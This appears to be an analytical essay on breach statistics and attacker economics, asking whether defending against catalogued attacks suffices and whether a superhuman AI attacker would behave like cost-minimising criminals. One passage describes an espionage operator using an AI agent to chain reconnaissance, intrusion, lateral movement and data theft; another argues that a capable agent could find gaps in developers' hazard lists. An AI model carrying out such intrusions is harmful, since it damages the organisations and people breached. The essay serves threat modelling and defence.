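# Attacker economics and the dominance of known techniques in breach data

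## The argument that a list of known attacks is enough

Breach data are records of how intruders got into organisations' computer systems and what they did there. Insurers, police forces, forensic firms and government agencies collect them, and the same few methods keep appearing: stolen passwords, deceptive emails, and software flaws whose fixes nobody had installed. The usual economic explanation is that reusing a method that still works takes little effort or money, whereas a new one takes time, skill or money, so attackers reuse what they have until it stops being profitable. Many people in security conclude that an organisation can get much of the protection it needs by defending against methods that are already documented.

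Enumeration means defending against a list of threats drawn up in advance, or using such a list to set safety triggers. The practice is old in computer security and newer in AI governance, where developers list the dangerous things a model might become able to do. It takes several steps to work out whether the record of past break-ins supports enumeration, and whether it would still do so if the attacker were an AI system better than any human team.

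### From a login to a theft

On the evening of 2 August 2022, an intruder logged in to Staffplan, a system belonging to Advanced, a British company that supplies software to health and care providers. The details come from ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025), in which the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, fined the company just over £3 million. The intruder needed only a working username and password to log in. About five and a half hours later, the intruder probably gained an administrator's powers by running a file that exploited a flaw in Netlogon, the part of Windows that checks who is logging in to a network. Over the next day the intruder moved through the company's networks, switched off antivirus software and copied out about 19 gigabytes of data, including medical records and, for 890 people, details of how to get into their homes. Ransomware, which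 locks a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment, started running some 29 hours after the first login.

None of this required a new technique. *Data Protection* (2018), a US Government Accountability Office (GAO) study of a different breach, defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a system, its security procedures, its controls or its implementation that an attacker could exploit. The password-only login fits that definition, though people mostly use the word for flaws in software. Microsoft had released a patch, an update that removes a flaw, for Netlogon in August 2020, nearly two years before the break-in. A month later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that attackers were already exploiting the flaw. It also had a CVE, the public identifier given to a disclosed software vulnerability, which was CVE-2020-1472. It was therefore a known vulnerability, meaning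 one already disclosed when the attacker exploited it. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before its maker has disclosed or patched it, so there is no patch to install.

The initial access vector is the means by which an intruder first gets in. At Advanced it was credential abuse, which covers logging in with stolen, guessed or reused passwords, keys or tokens. Investigators never found out where the password came from. The intruder may have bought it or obtained it through phishing or pretexting. Phishing uses a message to lure its reader into giving up a password or installing something harmful. Pretexting is live deception, often by telephone, in which the attacker talks a victim into giving access. Whoever records such a case can only classify it by the earliest step anyone saw.

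People arguing about cases like this often cite three public reference works, which record different things. The American non-profit MITRE maintains one of them, ATT&CK, which catalogs attackers' tactics (their aims at each stage, such as getting in or avoiding detection) and the techniques they use to achieve them. The login at Advanced would go under Valid Accounts (T1078), and disabling the antivirus under Impair Defenses (T1562).

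CISA KEV, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, lists individual flaws instead. According to CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a flaw qualifies if it has a CVE identifier, if there is reliable evidence that someone has exploited it or tried to (a failed attempt on a decoy machine counts), and if there is a clear action to take, usually installing a patch. Civilian federal agencies must then fix it by a deadline.

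Verizon, the American telecoms company, compiles its yearly Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR) from the case files of nearly a hundred contributors. It counts an incident as a breach only if data is confirmed to have reached someone unauthorised. In the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), exploiting vulnerabilities was the most common way in, at 31% of breaches, excluding staff errors and misuse by insiders. That category covers both two-year-old flaws and zero-days, so the figure doesn't show whether the flaws were old or new.

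### What "known" can mean

Advanced's intruder used a familiar technique and a familiar flaw, but intruders can also use familiar techniques with a new flaw. In July 2024 intruders broke into a US federal agency through GeoServer, a program for publishing map data. CISA later published an account of the intrusion that labelled the steps with ATT&CK numbers. The flaw had become public on 30 June. The intruders exploited it on 11 July, and CISA added it to KEV on 15 July. On 24 July the intruders exploited it again on a second server, which the agency had not yet patched and was still within the deadline for patching. An organisation that followed KEV strictly and met every deadline could therefore have lost both servers, the first because the flaw was not yet listed and the second because KEV allowed a few weeks to patch it.

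Yet the technique is not new. It is T1190 in ATT&CK, and MITRE's *Exploit Public-Facing Application* defines it as exploiting a weakness in an internet-facing system to get into a network, where the weakness may be a bug, a temporary glitch or a misconfiguration. That definition seems to cover almost any break-in through a web server. The text of the entry in Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1190 Exploit Public-Facing Application* cites an account of a zero-day in equipment from Fortinet, a maker of network security devices. ATT&CK already listed the technique on the day of that attack, though no catalog listed the flaw. Most zero-days are likewise new instances of old techniques.

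Knowing only the technique still helps a defender, though it doesn't let them patch. An organisation can expose fewer machines to the internet, separate them from its databases, and watch for what intruders usually do once inside. The federal agency caught the GeoServer intruders this way when monitoring software flagged a suspicious file on a database server, but they had already been in the network for three weeks.

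A list of known attacks can also miss how an attacker combines them. In 2017 intruders entered Equifax, the American credit bureau, through an unpatched flaw in Apache Struts, a toolkit for building web applications. The House Oversight Committee (2018) reported that they installed backdoors and then found a file of unencrypted usernames and passwords, which let them reach sensitive data elsewhere. Each step was ordinary, but the damage came from the flaw leading to the password file, which a list of software flaws would not include.

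With AI agents, the new part may be how known techniques are combined. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) used ATT&CK to classify what users had done with accounts that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had banned for malicious cyber activity. Everything observed fitted existing ATT&CK categories. The operator rated most dangerous, an espionage actor labelled GTG-1002, used a range of techniques much like that of dozens of middling operators. It differed in using an AI agent that linked reconnaissance, break-in, movement through the network and theft into one operation and decided for itself what to do next, a capability that has no ATT&CK number.

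The claim that everything fitted deserves some caution, because Guru and colleagues were translating written summaries into ATT&CK's terms, and that kind of translation tends to produce a term for most things. The danger rating is also Anthropic's own. Still, the finding about GTG-1002 illustrates well how a list can include every part of an attack but omit what makes it dangerous.

### From break-ins to hazard lists

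Developers of the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks, which tie precautions to hazards listed in advance. A typical entry names a capability, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon or mounting a damaging cyberattack, and commits the developer to testing for it and to strengthening safeguards once a model has it. An obvious objection is that a list includes only the hazards its writers thought of. Skilled adversaries look for gaps, and a system cleverer than the writers would presumably find gaps they cannot see. Supporters of the lists can cite breach data in reply, because computer security has long had both skilled adversaries and public lists of known attacks, and the adversaries mostly use the attacks on those lists.

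The comparison is looser than it sounds. Many hazards in a safety framework are outcomes, so an entry such as "damaging cyberattack" covers methods nobody has imagined yet, much as T1190 covers server flaws that haven't been discovered yet. A novel method is more likely to get past the tests and safeguards that a developer has built around familiar attack paths. CISA also adds a flaw to KEV only after somebody has exploited it or tried to, which is tolerable when the next potential victim can install a patch, but a list of catastrophes has to be good enough before the first one happens.

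Even so, the argument from breach data is a serious one, and it is easier to judge with its premises laid out:

1. Most breaches use techniques that are already on defenders' lists.
2. They do so because attackers keep their costs down.
3. Defending against the list therefore stops most of the harm.
4. A superhuman agent, meaning an AI system that finds and carries out attacks better than the best human teams with little or no human direction, would face the same incentives, and so would make the same choices.

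Premise 1 looks safe, but it is hard to refute if it refers to techniques in ATT&CK's sense. Categories such as T1190 are so wide that nearly any break-in will match one, so a high rate of matches reveals little. A run of attacks that fitted no category would refute the premise, but nobody should expect to see one. If "listed" means that the particular flaw was public, the premise could easily be false. It would fail, at least for break-ins through software, if most of the flaws that attackers exploited were zero-days at the time. It would also fail if undetected intrusions differ from the ones that reach Verizon's contributors, because it would then be true only of the recorded data.

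The cost explanation in premise 2 is an old one. GAO said in 2018 that off-the-shelf tools usually suffice and that attackers bring out custom-built ones when a target's defences justify them. But perhaps most attackers are not capable of anything else, or perhaps investigators mostly recognise what they have seen before. All three explanations would produce much the same tallies, so more tallies will not show which is right. Watching how attackers respond when prices change would help. If cost is the reason, they should abandon a method as it stops being profitable and spend on a zero-day when the target is worth it. Evidence that attackers routinely used new zero-days on targets that an old exploit would have opened, or kept using methods that had stopped working, would count against the premise.

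The argument depends most on premise 3, where one "therefore" combines two inferences. One is from the number of breaches to the amount of harm. If a handful of unlisted attacks did most of the damage, a defender could stop nearly every breach and still suffer most of the loss.

The other jump is harder to defend because premise 2 itself creates the problem. If attackers stay on the list because its methods are cheap, blocking all of them gives attackers a reason to leave it. If the cheapest method off the list costs some fixed amount, blocking the whole list deters attackers who value the target at less than that amount, while the rest pay it and get in another way. The harm that enumeration prevents therefore depends on how many attackers are in each group, which can't be determined from counts of what worked against organisations that had left the list open.

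People do read the tallies as evidence that controls work. *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* presents the latest DBIR as support for the power of the Center for Internet Security's recommended controls against the top attacks. The Center is a non-profit that publishes the list of controls and has an interest in promoting it. It may well be right, but showing this would require comparing losses between organisations that had put the controls in place and similar ones that had not. If the losses were about equal, that would be strong evidence against premise 3.

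Premise 4 could be right that an agent has "the same incentives" as criminals but wrong that it will make "the same choices". An agent might care as much as a criminal does about saving money and effort, but if it can find a new flaw almost as easily as it can look up an old one, it has no reason on those grounds to stay on the list. It may also have different goals. An attacker with a single goal of enormous value to it, and no plan to attack anyone else afterwards, has little use for an easy method that works on most targets if it doesn't work on the one target that matters.

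Current evidence on this premise is only indirect. Verizon found that most of the malware and tools attackers developed with AI help served well-known techniques, but those attackers were people using AI as an assistant. A better test would give a capable agent a target it could breach through either a known exploit or an undiscovered flaw, then record which route it chose and how much effort each took. The premise would gain support if the agent kept choosing the known exploit because it was quicker, but would be refuted if the agent routinely found new flaws with about the same effort, however sensitive to effort it was.

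## How intruders get in, according to incident reports

Most public figures on how break-ins begin come from a few companies that investigate them or collect other people's investigations, and their main findings conflict. Verizon's 2026 DBIR ranks software flaws first. Phishing leads in the latest quarterly figures from Cisco Talos, the networking company's security research and response group (Johnson, *IR trends Q3 2026*, 2026). Unit 42, the incident response arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, puts identity-based entry at 65% in its 2026 report. Much of the conflict arises because the companies label entry methods differently, serve different clients and calculate percentages from different totals. These differences also limit what the figures can show about premise 1, the claim that most breaches use techniques already on defenders' lists.

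### How Verizon builds its percentages

Verizon's contributors include forensic firms, police forces, law firms, cyber insurers and industry groups that share information about attacks. Verizon adds its own investigations and incidents already in the public record. The 2026 edition covers more than 31,000 incidents between 1 November 2024 and 31 October 2025. More than 22,000 of them counted as breaches, the most Verizon has examined in one edition.

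Contributors keep their records in different forms, so Verizon's analysts translate the cases into a common coding scheme, the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing (VERIS). A VERIS record covers who acted, what they did, which systems or people it affected, and whether data was exposed, altered or made unavailable. The scheme sorts actions into seven broad categories, including hacking, malware, social attacks and error, and then into narrower varieties. For example, phishing is a variety of social attack, and exploiting a vulnerability is a variety of hacking.

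A breach often involves several actions. For the entry figures, the analysts count only the earliest action they can determine, and they leave out staff errors and misuse by insiders. For the break-in at Advanced, a coder would record the use of someone else's password, the exploitation of the Netlogon flaw and the ransomware, but only the use of the password would count towards the entry figures.

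Year-on-year comparisons need some care because the contributors change. Verizon also expanded its bulk collection of data on large extortion and espionage campaigns and on ransomware groups' activity for the 2026 edition. If one group uses the same flaw against hundreds of organisations, bulk collection can add hundreds of breaches that all began the same way. The extra cases make the data more complete, but some of the change between editions may come from better counting.

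### The 2026 entry figures

Attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability in 31% of breaches, up from 20% in the previous edition. Phishing stayed at 16%. Credential abuse, the most common way in the year before, fell from 22% to 13%, and pretexting accounted for 6%.

The fall in credential abuse is partly due to a change in Verizon's categories. Verizon had not previously tracked pretexting as a way in, and pretexting and credential abuse often occur in the same breach. For example, a caller might persuade a help desk to reset a password and then log in with it. Under the new categories, the deception can count as the first step, whereas before, the case might have been recorded as credential abuse. Verizon calculates that credential abuse would have stood at 16% under the old categories, so the change explains three points of the nine-point fall.

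The change was made because several prominent ransomware attacks that year had begun with pretexting, and the defences against it differ from those against phishing. Many companies train staff to spot phishing by sending them fake phishing emails. Protecting a help desk from a persuasive caller requires rules about what its staff may do for someone whose identity they can't confirm. This is harder because their job is to be helpful.

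Passwords still matter despite the remaining six-point fall, and the entry figures alone understate the role of stolen credentials. Credential abuse occurs at some stage in 39% of breaches, three times its share at entry. Exploitation of vulnerabilities accounts for 31% of first steps and occurs in 32% of breaches overall, although the two percentages have slightly different bases. In these data, attackers use software flaws mainly to get in and often turn to credentials later, as Equifax's intruders did.

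The four shares add up to 66%. Verizon describes its chart as a selection of entry routes and does not itemise the other 34%. The analysts had already excluded staff mistakes and dishonest insiders, so those can't account for it. The 34% presumably includes other familiar methods, such as fake download pages, which Verizon calls baiting, and may include breaches whose first step nobody could classify.

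The base of Verizon's entry chart seems to contain nearly every breach by an outsider, whether or not anyone traced the way in. Verizon counts 22,625 breaches in all and puts 1,750 in its pattern for errors and 766 in its pattern for insider misuse. Subtracting both leaves 20,109, which is close to the chart's base of 20,023. The evidence is mixed, though, because Verizon heads another version of the chart "Known initial access vectors" and gives it a base of 19,905.

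Exploitation's share of breaches with a known beginning depends on what the remainder contains. If the remainder is all untraced entries, the share is 31 of every 66, or 47%. If it is all other identified methods, the share stays at the headline 31%. The true share is probably somewhere between. The remainder isn't evidence of new techniques in either case, but the four familiar categories account for only two-thirds of all the breaches.

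### One phone call, several labels

Verizon describes a trick used in several of the breaches it examined. The attackers sign an employee up for so many mailing lists that spam floods the inbox. Someone claiming to be from the IT help desk then contacts the employee over Microsoft Teams, a workplace messaging program, and offers to fix the problem if the employee shares access to the computer. Once the employee agrees, the attacker can work from inside the company using tools the company has approved.

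Verizon classes deception by phone as pretexting because it happens live. Johnson discusses calls from fake help desks, which persuade victims to allow remote access, under phishing. Mandiant, which is part of Google Cloud, has a separate category for voice phishing. The same call could therefore be counted as pretexting, phishing or voice phishing, depending on whom the victim hired to investigate it.

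*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises Mandiant's investigations from 2025. Exploits were the most common way in for the sixth year running, at 32% of intrusions, followed by voice phishing at 11% and prior compromise at 10%. Email phishing had dropped to 6%. Stolen credentials accounted for 9%, according to Mandiant's full report.

Mandiant's figure for exploits is almost the same as Verizon's, but its phishing figure is 6%, compared with Verizon's 16%. Much of that gap exists because the two companies define their categories differently. Verizon's phishing category includes text messages as well as email, and its pretexting category includes deception by email thread as well as by voice. Adding Mandiant's two kinds of phishing gives 17%, and adding Verizon's phishing and pretexting gives 22%, which reduces the gap from ten points to five.

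"Prior compromise" is hard to compare with the other categories because it is defined by who opened the way in, not how. One criminal gets into a network and passes the access to another, who then deploys ransomware or steals data. The first may be an initial access broker, who breaks into organisations and sells the access. According to Kutscher, this route began 30% of the ransomware operations that Mandiant investigated, double the share in 2024. The first criminal often uses a malicious advertisement or ClickFix, a web page that poses as a robot check and tells visitors to paste a command into their own computer.

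When a ransomware gang follows another intruder who got in through a malicious page, an investigator who traces the case to its beginning could record the page as the way in, while one who starts with the gang's arrival would record a prior compromise. The median time between the first intruder's entry and the second's arrival fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. By 2025, the first intruder was often installing the second's preferred tools in advance.

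Unit 42's 65% is harder to reconcile. Identity-based entry presumably includes stolen passwords, phishing for passwords and tokens, and at least some telephone deception. Grouping phishing, credential abuse and pretexting in Verizon's data gives 35% of all the breaches in the chart, or 53% if only the four named routes are counted. Grouping voice phishing, email phishing and stolen credentials in Mandiant's data gives 26%, or 36% if every prior compromise is included. This puts identity ahead of exploits in Verizon's data, and possibly in Mandiant's, but neither total reaches 65%. The remaining difference must have another source, such as the clients or a still broader definition.

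Counting what happens after entry can easily exaggerate the role of identity in how intruders get in. Cisco Talos' *IR trends Q2 2026* (2026) reports that responders found abuse of authentication in 65% of cases from April to June 2026. This matches Unit 42's figure only by coincidence, because Talos was counting security weaknesses, such as ways around multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity on top of a password). It recorded methods of entry separately, with phishing the most common, and a single case could appear under both headings.

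### Whose cases, and out of how many

Talos reports every quarter, so its figures also show how fast a ranking can change when the caseload is small. Exploitation of internet-facing applications appeared in fewer than 10% of its cases in April to June 2025. The share rose to more than 60% in the next quarter, according to Cisco Talos' *IR trends Q3 2025* (2025). It then fell to nearly 40% in Cisco Talos' *IR trends Q4 2025* and to 18% in the first quarter of 2026, before rising to a third in Johnson's figures for July to September.

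The jump in 2025 came largely from ToolShell, an attack on on-premises Microsoft SharePoint servers through flaws that became public that July. Many of the victims called in Talos at about the same time. Talos attributes the later decline to emergency patches and better detection. The rise and fall therefore don't show that attackers repeatedly changed their minds about how to break in.

The ToolShell attacks may also partly account for both Verizon's 31% and Mandiant's 32%, since both annual datasets include the summer of 2025, when the attacks peaked. The agreement between the two figures is therefore stronger evidence about the year they cover than about the next one.

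For January to March 2026, Cisco Talos published estimated counts alongside its percentages for how intruders got in. It listed five sightings of phishing, four of valid accounts (its term for logging in with compromised credentials), three of exploited public-facing applications and three of drive-by compromise, which here included fake software sites pushed up the search results. Valid accounts made up 24% of cases with a known means of entry and exploits 18%, which would fit four and three cases out of 17. If that total is roughly right, valid accounts ranked second, ahead of exploits by only one case. Even in a random sample of 17, three exploits would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 6% to 41%.

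Verizon's dataset of 20,023 breaches is large enough that random error on the 31% would be less than one percentage point. But neither dataset is a random sample, so even a large caseload can be unrepresentative. Organisations enter these figures because they called a particular firm, made an insurance claim, reported a crime or appeared in public data about a campaign.

The clients differ too. The sectors Mandiant investigated most often in 2025 were high technology, at 17% of its investigations, and finance, at 14.6%. At Cisco Talos in early 2026, the top sectors were public administration and health care, at 24% each, and Talos describes public bodies as often short of money and reliant on old equipment. A town council with ageing servers probably has different weak points from a software company whose staff work mainly in cloud services.

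The datasets also contain different mixes of crimes. Ransomware featured in 48% of Verizon's breaches, whereas ransomware and its preliminary stages made up 27% of Johnson's cases. Mandiant found prior compromise three times as often in ransomware operations as in intrusions generally, so a caseload with more ransomware should show more prior compromise. Talos also counts attacks that its responders stopped early, which Verizon's entry figures leave out unless data had already reached someone unauthorised.

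Phishing's share also depends on whether the total includes cases where the entry point is unknown. For April to June 2026, Cisco Talos attributes over half of all cases to phishing in one passage, and over half of the cases with a known entry point in another. Both could be true, but the second doesn't imply the first. If a firm handled 20 cases, found that nine began with phishing and failed to trace four, phishing would account for 45% of all cases but 56% of the traced ones. The difference could matter for that quarter because 42% of cases involved inadequate logs or visibility, and in several of them responders couldn't establish how the intruder got in.

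The table sets out the bases behind the figures from Verizon, Mandiant and Talos.

| Source | Sample | Period | Denominator | Main ways in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon | Over 22,000 breaches, from nearly 100 contributors, its own cases and public reports | Nov 2024 to Oct 2025 | 20,023 breaches without staff error or insider misuse | Exploits 31%, phishing 16%, credential abuse 13%, pretexting 6% |
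| Kutscher | Mandiant's investigations, over 500,000 hours of work | 2025 | Intrusions; treatment of untraced entries not stated | Exploits 32%, voice phishing 11%, prior compromise 10%, email phishing 6% |
| Cisco Talos | Its own response cases, perhaps 17 with a known entry | Jan to Mar 2026 | Cases with a known entry | Phishing over a third, valid accounts 24%, exploits 18% |
| Cisco Talos | Its own response cases, number not given | Apr to Jun 2026 | Given both as all cases and as cases with a known entry | Phishing over half |
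| Johnson | Talos response cases, number not given | Jul to Sep 2026 | All cases | Phishing just over a third, exploits a third |

### Familiar techniques, unidentified flaws

The companies disagree much more about the order of the techniques than about which ones belong near the top. Exploited software, deceptive messages or calls, and stolen credentials recur in all three datasets, and defenders have long had names for them. Talos routinely files its cases under ATT&CK numbers. The incident reports support the broad reading of premise 1, in which "listed" refers to the general technique, whichever labels and denominators we use, though categories as wide as T1190 make that reading easy to support.

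Under the narrower reading, a technique counts as known only if the particular flaw was already public when the attacker used it. Verizon's entry figures don't separate known flaws from zero-days, although people who summarise the DBIR often describe the whole 31% as breaches through known vulnerabilities.

The mistake is easy to make because Verizon follows the entry figures with a long analysis of how slowly organisations patch the flaws in CISA KEV. That analysis counts listed flaws and how often scanners find them unpatched, but it doesn't match them to the breaches in the 31%, so readers can't use it to work out how many of those breaches involved a listed flaw. Verizon partly attributes a rise in exploitation within one group of breaches, basic attacks on web applications, to several large cases in which organisations had left flaws unpatched. But that group contains 2,281 breaches,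 about a tenth of the total, and Verizon also mentions an increase in zero-days in the same edition.

Mandiant's 32% has the same limitation. Kutscher reports that the mean time to exploit a vulnerability had fallen to an estimated minus seven days, meaning that exploitation began, on average, a week before the patch came out. This challenges the assumption that exploited flaws are old, but the average counts each flaw once, regardless of how many intrusions it was used in. A zero-day used against three victims and an old flaw used against three thousand would count equally.

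Talos names some of the flaws that intruders exploit. Johnson describes long-running espionage against telecommunications companies, most of which Talos attributes to Chinese state-sponsored groups, including one known as Salt Typhoon. The intruders routinely got in with valid credentials and with CVE-2023-20198, a flaw with a 2023 identifier in the web interface of Cisco network equipment. State-backed attackers could presumably obtain something newer, so their reliance on an old flaw fits the cost explanation. This is one set of cases, though, and Talos doesn't publish a count of intrusions for each flaw.

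The importance of the missing split for premise 1 depends on the size of the other categories. Phishing, credential abuse and pretexting began 35% of Verizon's breaches, and they ordinarily need no undisclosed flaw. On the narrow reading, and counting none of the unitemised 34%, listed methods account for more than half of all breaches only if about half of the exploitation breaches involved flaws that were already public. The listed share would be close to 66% if nearly all of them did, and close to 35% if nearly all involved zero-days. Narrowing that range requires evidence about individual flaws, including when each became public, when attackers first used it, and how many victims there were.

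## Which software flaws are exploited, and how soon

Catalogs of exploited flaws add some of the evidence missing from Verizon's entry figures by recording when each flaw became public and when someone first reported an attack on it. But like Mandiant's average, they count flaws rather than intrusions.

### How a flaw gets into a catalog

When CISA issued a new patching directive in June 2026, it kept its three conditions for adding a flaw to the KEV list: a CVE identifier, evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy. CISA doesn't accept scans for vulnerable machines as evidence of exploitation, nor does it accept proof-of-concept code, which researchers write to show that a flaw can be exploited. Even a flaw that would be very easy to exploit therefore stays off the list until someone uses it in an attack.

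CISA gets evidence of exploitation from researchers, software makers, partners and commercial intelligence services. According to SC Media's *CISA details Known Exploited Vulnerabilities considerations*, the agency adds a flaw to its catalog within 24 hours of receiving that evidence.

Sometimes the remedy for an exploited flaw is to replace the software rather than patch it. In November 2026 CISA listed a flaw in Idunno.AntiCsrf, an old open-source library that protects website forms against forged requests. Help Net Security's *Exploited* (2026) explains that a patch is unlikely because the project has been dormant for years, so the advice is to replace the library. Attackers were already testing the flaw on live sites about a week after researchers disclosed it.

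The word "known" in the catalog's name means that CISA knows attackers have exploited the flaw, whether or not it was public when they began. CISA lists a flaw only after it has been exploited, so any entry may have been a zero-day when attackers first used it. Someone who finds that an intruder used a flaw on the KEV list still has to check whether the flaw was listed, or even public, on the day of the intrusion.

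The date a flaw is listed is also a poor guide to its age. SC Media's *CISA adds five vulnerabilities to exploited list amid China-linked cyber espionage concerns* (2026) describes a batch that agencies had to fix by 11 October 2026. Two of the flaws have identifiers from 2015, and the others date from 2016, 2021 and 2023. The 2016 flaw is in Apache Struts, and the intruders who breached Equifax used a different flaw in the same toolkit.

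VulnCheck, a company that sells data on exploited flaws, offers a free catalog that is broader than CISA's. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports 495 additions in the first half of 2026. CISA added 146 in the same six months, according to the monthly totals in 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Additions by Month*.

Much of the difference comes from who is monitoring for exploitation. For VulnCheck's 495 flaws, 79 sources were the first to report exploitation. CISA was first for only 19 flaws, while Patchstack was first for 70. Patchstack assigns CVE identifiers to flaws in plugins (add-ons) for WordPress, a content management system used to run websites. Content management systems account for a third of the additions. VulnCheck links the rise in exploited CVEs since 2024 to Patchstack and two similar firms, which began assigning identifiers to plugin flaws in large numbers. Some of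 that rise therefore reflects better labelling of attacks that were probably happening anyway.

VulnCheck also runs canaries, which are real vulnerable machines set out to attract attackers. They recorded exploitation of 61 of the 495 flaws, and only 12 of those 61 were in CISA KEV. Two of the 49 missing flaws were in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. Attackers used them to get in, collect passwords and keys, and install software that mines cryptocurrency. A flaw's absence from KEV is therefore weak evidence that nobody is exploiting it. VulnCheck has a commercial reason to point out what CISA misses, but that probably doesn't explain a gap this large.

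Other catalogs also differ in size. GCVE's *KEV catalogs* lists 1,307 entries in a catalog drawn from the decoy machines of the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that monitors internet attacks, and 2,804 in another called Previdian. Because the catalogs differ this much, any claim that attackers mostly use "listed" flaws needs to name the list.

### How few flaws attackers use

CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog is growing faster. CISA added 187 flaws in 2023, 185 in 2024 and 245 in 2025, according to heise online's *CISA catalog of attacked vulnerabilities grew by 20 percent in 2025* (2026). The total reached 1,484 at the end of 2025 and, by 0dayNews' count, 1,805 by late November 2026. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions up to 27 November, 45% more than its figure of 224 for 2025, which seems to cover the same part of the year.

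This is still a tiny share of disclosed flaws. Researchers and software makers had published more than 67,000 CVEs in 2026 by mid-September, and IT Pro's *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (2026) cites a forecast of 96,000 for the year. CISA had added between 203 and 246 flaws by then, or roughly one for every 300 new CVEs.

VulnCheck's broader catalog gives a higher ratio, but that ratio is also small and falling. In the second half of 2023, the company added 2.7 exploited flaws for every 100 new CVEs. By the first half of 2026, it was adding 1.4, and flaws found with the help of AI had been exploited at about the same rate. The number of newly exploited flaws still rose by 10% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, but the ratio fell because the number of new CVEs rose by 45%.

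The ratio mixes flaws of different ages, so it isn't the probability that attackers will exploit a given new flaw. Many of the exploited flaws in the numerator became public years before the CVEs in the denominator, and attackers may still exploit the new CVEs in later years. A fairer comparison follows flaws from the date they became public. The number exploited within 31 days of publication hardly changed, even though the number of new flaws grew a great deal. It was about 200 for CVEs published in the first half of 2026, close to VulnCheck's figures of 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025.

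That is roughly what the cost explanation predicts. Attackers who already have enough working methods would ignore most new flaws, whereas attackers who were short of flaws should have exploited more of them as the supply grew. But the extra CVEs may also be of little use to attackers because they affect obscure programs or have trivial effects. The comparison can't show whether attackers didn't need more flaws or found few of the new ones worth exploiting.

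### From publication to first exploitation

For each of the 495 flaws, VulnCheck measured the time from the publication of the CVE to the earliest evidence of exploitation.

| Earliest evidence of exploitation | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 116 | 23.4% |
| 1 to 31 days after | 75 | 15.2% |
| 32 to 365 days after | 156 | 31.5% |
| 1 to 2 years after | 56 | 11.3% |
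| 2 to 4 years after | 37 | 7.5% |
| More than 4 years after | 55 | 11.1% |

The top row only approximates the share of zero-days, because it includes flaws that attackers first used on the day of publication, and because a vendor can release a patch before anyone publishes the CVE. The other 77% were already public at their first recorded use, and for 30% of all the flaws, that use came more than a year after publication. The true share of zero-days could be higher, because attackers may have used some flaws before the first recorded date without anyone noticing.

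In 2025, 28.9% of the flaws were exploited on or before publication, a higher share than in early 2026, and the median delay was longer, at 120 days compared with 80. Both figures can fall together if more flaws are exploited soon after publication. Half of the 2026 flaws had been exploited by day 80, so about 27% of the total were first exploited between the day after publication and day 80. In 2025 fewer than half had been exploited by day 80, which leaves at most 21% for the same period. Defenders in early 2026 therefore had advance notice of a larger share of the flaws, but less time to act on it.

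Mandiant reports a mean time-to-exploit of about minus seven days for 2025, which looks incompatible with a median of 80 days. Kutscher lists Mandiant's mean as 63 days in 2018 and minus one day in 2024.

An average of this kind doesn't show what share of flaws attackers exploited before a patch came out. Suppose attackers first exploit one flaw 60 days before its patch, a second on the day of its patch, a third 10 days after and a fourth 22 days after. The mean is minus seven days, although attackers exploited only one of the four before its patch.

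The choice between a mean and a median can't explain the whole gap, though. In VulnCheck's data, 30% of the flaws took more than a year. With a set like that, the mean could be minus seven days only if attackers had started exploiting the other 70% more than five months early, on average, which is hard to believe. The two companies must be measuring different sets of flaws, and Mandiant's can contain few that attackers first exploit years later. Mandiant's set probably leans towards the business software and network equipment its investigators encounter, while much of VulnCheck's consists of website plugins.

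The two sources also measure the delay before exploitation from different events. VulnCheck counts from the publication of the CVE and Kutscher from the release of the patch. These often happen together, but the AntiCsrf library is abandoned. Its delay was about a week by VulnCheck's measure and may never be countable by Kutscher's, because a patch may never be released.

So both figures can be right. The long fall in Mandiant's measure is good evidence that attackers now exploit the flaws it covers much sooner than they did in 2018, but it doesn't show that they exploit most flaws before a patch exists.

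*Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's annual count of zero-days, lists 90 that attackers exploited in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023. Charrier and colleagues see the count settling within the 60 to 100 range of the past several years. In only six months, VulnCheck recorded 116 flaws exploited on or before publication, so the two counts must differ in their criteria, the products they cover, or both. On either count, new zero-days number in the tens or low hundreds a year, compared with tens of thousands of new CVEs.

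The steady count of zero-days is compatible with the falling mean time-to-exploit. The mean can drop if attackers exploit some zero-days for longer before a patch is released, or if they start exploiting other flaws sooner after one.

### Daily attacks on old flaws

Attackers may keep exploiting a flaw long after its first use. Verizon examined this later activity using data from Empirical Security, which tracks exploitation. Of the 1,526 flaws in CISA KEV in February 2026, 991 had shown some activity in the previous 12 months. The analysts grouped these by how often the activity appeared. Nearly half were classed as "Persistent", with activity on an average of 96% of days.

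Of the persistent flaws, 80% had entered the CVE database before 2024, so organisations had about two years or more to patch them.

Most of the flaws in the catalog are old, which makes that 80% less striking. CISA had listed about 1,054 flaws by the end of 2023 (the 1,484 at the end of 2025, minus those added in 2024 and 2025), and all of them were public by then. They made up 69% of the February 2026 catalog, not counting other old flaws that CISA listed later. The finding shows that attackers still try old flaws every day, but it is much weaker evidence that they prefer them to newer ones.

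Activity on a flaw may also consist entirely of failed attempts. Automated attempts take almost no effort to repeat, so an attacker can keep sending an exploit to every address on the internet long after most organisations have installed the patch.

Verizon describes KEV as "a timestamp and not a timeline" because an entry records that exploitation began but not whether it stopped. To fill in the timeline, the analysts modelled how likely a flaw is to be exploited again after a quiet period. They followed about 1,000 flaws over six years, recording for each day how long it had been since each flaw was last exploited and whether it was exploited again in the next 30 days. This gave roughly 1.4 million observations.

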